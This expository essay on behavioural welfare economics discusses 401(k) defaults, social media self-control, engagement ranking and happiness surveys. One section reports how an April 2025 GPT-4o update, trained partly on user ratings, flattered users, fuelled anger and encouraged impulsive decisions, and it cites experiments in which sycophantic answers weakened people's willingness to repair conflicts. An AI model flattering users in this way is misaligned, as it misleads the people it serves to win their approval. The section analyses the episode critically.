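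Someone who hears the facts and still buys the same bulb may have known them already or may not have taken them in. The stores displayed information about energy use, which supports the first explanation, but they also stocked hundreds of products that could distract shoppers. Allcott and Taubinsky infer from the information's small effect that shoppers' mistakes were small, which would strengthen the case against the ban.

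### How to read a passive saver

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. When the employer sets a default contribution, many employees keep it. They may be content with it, or they may be putting off a decision they would be glad to have made.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show how much turns on the difference. Let $u(x)$ be the value an employee puts on contributing $x$, let $x^*$ be the contribution the employee likes best, and let $d$ be the default. The employee opts out if

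$$u(x^*) - u(d) > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is an "as-if" cost. The employee behaves as if opting out cost this much, whether or not it does. An employee who opts out ends up with a welfare of

$$u(x^*) - \pi\gamma,$$

where $\pi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the cost that is real. If people stay put because the paperwork and the thinking are a burden, $\pi$ is 1. If they simply forget that they could change the contribution, it is 0, and if they overestimate the effort, it is somewhere in between. Choices can reveal $\gamma$ but not $\pi$, because $\pi$ doesn't appear in the condition for opting out.

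Goldin and Reck fitted the model to records from a firm that added 50 cents to every dollar its employees saved, up to 6 per cent of salary. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average as-if cost of opting out was $2,028. They compared a default of 6 per cent, which the fewest employees would opt out of, with a rule that everyone must pick a contribution. The rule is ideal if the cost is imaginary, because all employees get the contribution they like best and lose nothing by choosing it. But if the cost is real, the rule imposes it on everyone, including the tenth of employees who act as if opting out would cost more than $6,000.

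The firm should make people choose if less than 8 per cent of the as-if cost, or about $162, is real, and set the 6 per cent default if more is. Goldin and Reck use wages, rather than the savings data, to judge how much is real. At the median employee's wage of $19 an hour, opting out would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162. They think that is implausibly long, which favours making people choose. This argument assumes that an hour spent on pension forms is about as unpleasant as an hour at work, and they concede that some people might pay a good deal more to avoid the forms.

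A cautious employer might still prefer the default. Compared with giving everyone their favourite contribution at no cost, the 6 per cent default leaves the median employee $160 to $200 a year worse off, whatever the value of $\pi$. Making people choose leaves that employee between $0 and $1,760 worse off, depending on $\pi$. If every value of $\pi$ were equally likely, the expected losses would be about $160 for the default and $920 for making people choose. But assuming this means setting aside the evidence about hours and wages.

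People may also choose badly when they make an active decision. If employees who do so save about 7 per cent less than they should, making people choose is no longer the best policy, even if none of the as-if cost is real. Goldin and Reck note that estimates of the share of Americans who save enough range from less than half to more than four-fifths.

The uncertainty about passive savers doesn't affect the choice if the employer only has to pick a default between 0 and 15 per cent of salary, because 6 per cent is best for every value of $\pi$. That default brings in the largest contribution from the employer. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compared several psychological explanations of default effects, including procrastination, inattention and anchoring. According to Goldin and Reck, they also found that the best default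 hardly depended on the explanation.

Experiments can narrow down the explanations for why defaults affect choices. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 per cent to their savings would have. Further experiments led them to attribute the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Goldin and Reck reply that a planner who knows the mechanism still has to decide how much of it counts towards the employee's welfare. If an employee hates thinking about old age, sparing her the thought may benefit her or may only help her avoid something she needs to do.

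Even the size of the as-if switching cost depends on the model. Choukhmane (2025) studied more than 100 American retirement plans and a representative panel of people in the United Kingdom in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*. Automatic enrolment raised saving substantially after 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months. A model of people who plan their saving over a lifetime fits this pattern with a switching cost of only about $250. Employees who can catch up later lose little by waiting, so a small cost is enough to explain the delay.

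Employees' statements seem to support the view that passive saving is a mistake. In a 2001 survey described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68 per cent of employees at a large American firm felt they were saving too little. About 24 per cent planned to save more soon, but only 3 per cent did. These employees may have wanted to save more and failed to act, but it is also easy to tell a surveyor that one ought to save more, since saying so doesn't reduce one's spending money.

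### Time spent and time well spent

In their 2022 paper *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people mean what they say about social media by giving them an easy way to act on it. About 2,000 American smartphone users installed an app that recorded their screen time. Some could also use it to set themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but this group cut its use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent. Another group was paid to use these apps less for a few weeks and continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

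Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Their estimate assumes that people are right when they set limits on their use and wrong when they later want to keep scrolling. Bernheim's alternative account of impatience also applies here, since people might worry too much about wasted time when they plan tomorrow and judge the pleasure of scrolling correctly when it comes. Setting a limit, even a free one, is still better evidence than a survey answer because the person accepts a real restriction.

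Platforms usually rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or share. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this ranking with users' stated wishes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for about 800 users and posts those users would have seen in chronological order. They asked the users about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The algorithm showed more posts that were angry and hostile to the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it picked, although they slightly preferred its selection overall.

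We can conclude that the algorithm serves users badly on politics only if we trust their answers over their clicks. People may click on an insult because they can't resist it, or they may enjoy it and not want to admit that to a researcher. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking posts by users' stated wishes reduced hostile content but might show people more posts from their own political side.

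Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how more use can mean less benefit. In their model, an impulsive side of the user keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting, while a reflective side weighs the value of the posts against the time they take. Here is a simplified version. A woman opens an app that has $n$ posts worth $v$ each to her, and every post she looks at costs her $c$ in time. When the good posts run out she would like to stop, but each further post, which is worth nothing to her, tempts her with probability $p$. On average she looks at $p/(1-p)$ of these, so her net benefit is

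$$n(v-c) - c\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose there are five good posts worth 4 each, looking at any post subtracts 1 from her gain, and $p$ is 0.5. She looks at six posts on average and gains 14. If the company makes the worthless posts more tempting, so that $p$ is 0.9, she looks at 14 posts and gains only 6. If it finds eight more good posts instead, she also looks at 14 posts, but gains 38. A company that measures only use can't tell these two changes apart.

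Her decision to open the app at all is more informative. If $p$ reaches 0.95, she can expect to lose 4 on each visit, and she will delete the app if she foresees this. So a company could learn something from who leaves, provided the reflective side makes that decision and foresees the scrolling correctly. The model also assumes that the reflective side's valuation is the one that counts.

### When users rate an AI assistant

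In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

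Before the release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that the assistant's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the company changed several things at once.

Myra Cheng and colleagues ran controlled experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released later in 2025. Some participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on their ratings would have made the assistant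 more flattering, regardless of who was right in each conflict. Whether that would have harmed the participants depends on whether they should have made peace, and some may have been in the right.

### Reported happiness as the standard

If ratings and clicks are unreliable, researchers could ask people how happy they are and judge policies by the answers. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones examined how closely happiness and choice agree in their 2012 paper *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They described pairs of options to patients in Denver waiting rooms, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample, such as a well-paid job that left less time for sleep and a lower-paid job that left more. Respondents said which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

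The two answers agreed about 83 per cent of the time. When they differed, people often said they would choose the option that they expected to give them more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. Someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy may be making a mistake, or may care about things other than happiness. Both answers were hypothetical, so the study measures how often people's two predictions agree and can't show what they would actually do or feel.

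Bernheim objects that a report of happiness isn't the same as happiness. If a gunman threatens to shoot anyone who doesn't claim to be extremely happy, reported happiness will rise while well-being falls. A researcher can throw out answers given at gunpoint, but milder pressures are harder to exclude. Suppose a policy cuts incomes by 5 per cent and also makes complaining unfashionable. Reported happiness might rise, and a researcher would already need some idea of how people really felt to decide whether to discount their answers.

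He also argues that researchers have to decide whose perspective counts. A woman of 25 may be satisfied with a life that she regrets at 50, and a question about life satisfaction records only her view on the day she answers. Averaging her answers over a lifetime requires weights, which researchers can't derive from the answers themselves.

People's habits in using the scale can even reverse a result. Bernheim's example is a study by Gruber and Mullainathan, who found that smokers reported more happiness where cigarette taxes were higher. This could mean that the taxes helped smokers to quit, as they wished to. But suppose that smokers' well-being is 10 on good days and 0 on bad days, and that a tax lowers both by 1, so that the average falls from 5 to 4. Suppose also that smokers report how they feel compared with what they are used to, and barely distinguish between levels near the top of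 the range or near the bottom. Bernheim writes such a report as

$$h = Q(u) - \alpha\,Q(\bar{u}),$$

where $u$ is well-being that day, $\bar{u}$ is its usual level, and $Q$ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let $Q$ be 10 at 10, 9.9 at 9, 5 at 5, 3 at 4, 0 at 0 and −0.1 at −1. The report on a good day then rises from 7.5 to 8.4, and on a bad day from −2.5 to −1.6. Every smoker is worse off and reports being happier.

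We don't know that anyone uses a happiness scale this way, and the example depends on a fairly specific $Q$. A researcher could avoid such questions by defining welfare as reported happiness, much as Bernheim defines it in terms of choice. The researcher would then have to count the gunman's threat as an improvement.

### What agreement between sources adds

Researchers sometimes defend happiness surveys by pointing out that the answers correlate with brain activity and other physical measurements. Bernheim calls this circular, because the correlation shows only that the measurements have something in common, which need not be well-being.

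Agreement between sources can still be good evidence if they are likely to go wrong in different ways. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a man would be better off using social media less. The man sets himself a limit, says he wants to cut down, and reports feeling happier after a week away. If each of these is 80 per cent likely if he would be better off and 30 per cent likely if he wouldn't, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the others, the odds become $(0.8/0.3)^3$, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of about 95 per cent.

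But if he has picked up the idea that scrolling is shameful, that idea alone could produce all three signs. If the three always occur together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 73 per cent. If the shame would produce them whether or not social media was bad for him, the odds stay even, no matter how many more such signs the researcher collects.

Researchers can reduce this risk by combining kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. An eager experimenter might influence what people buy after a talk about electricity costs, but would find it harder to influence what they buy a year later. The figures of 80 and 30 per cent are harder to check, because estimating them would require a group of people for whom somebody already knew whether less social media was better.
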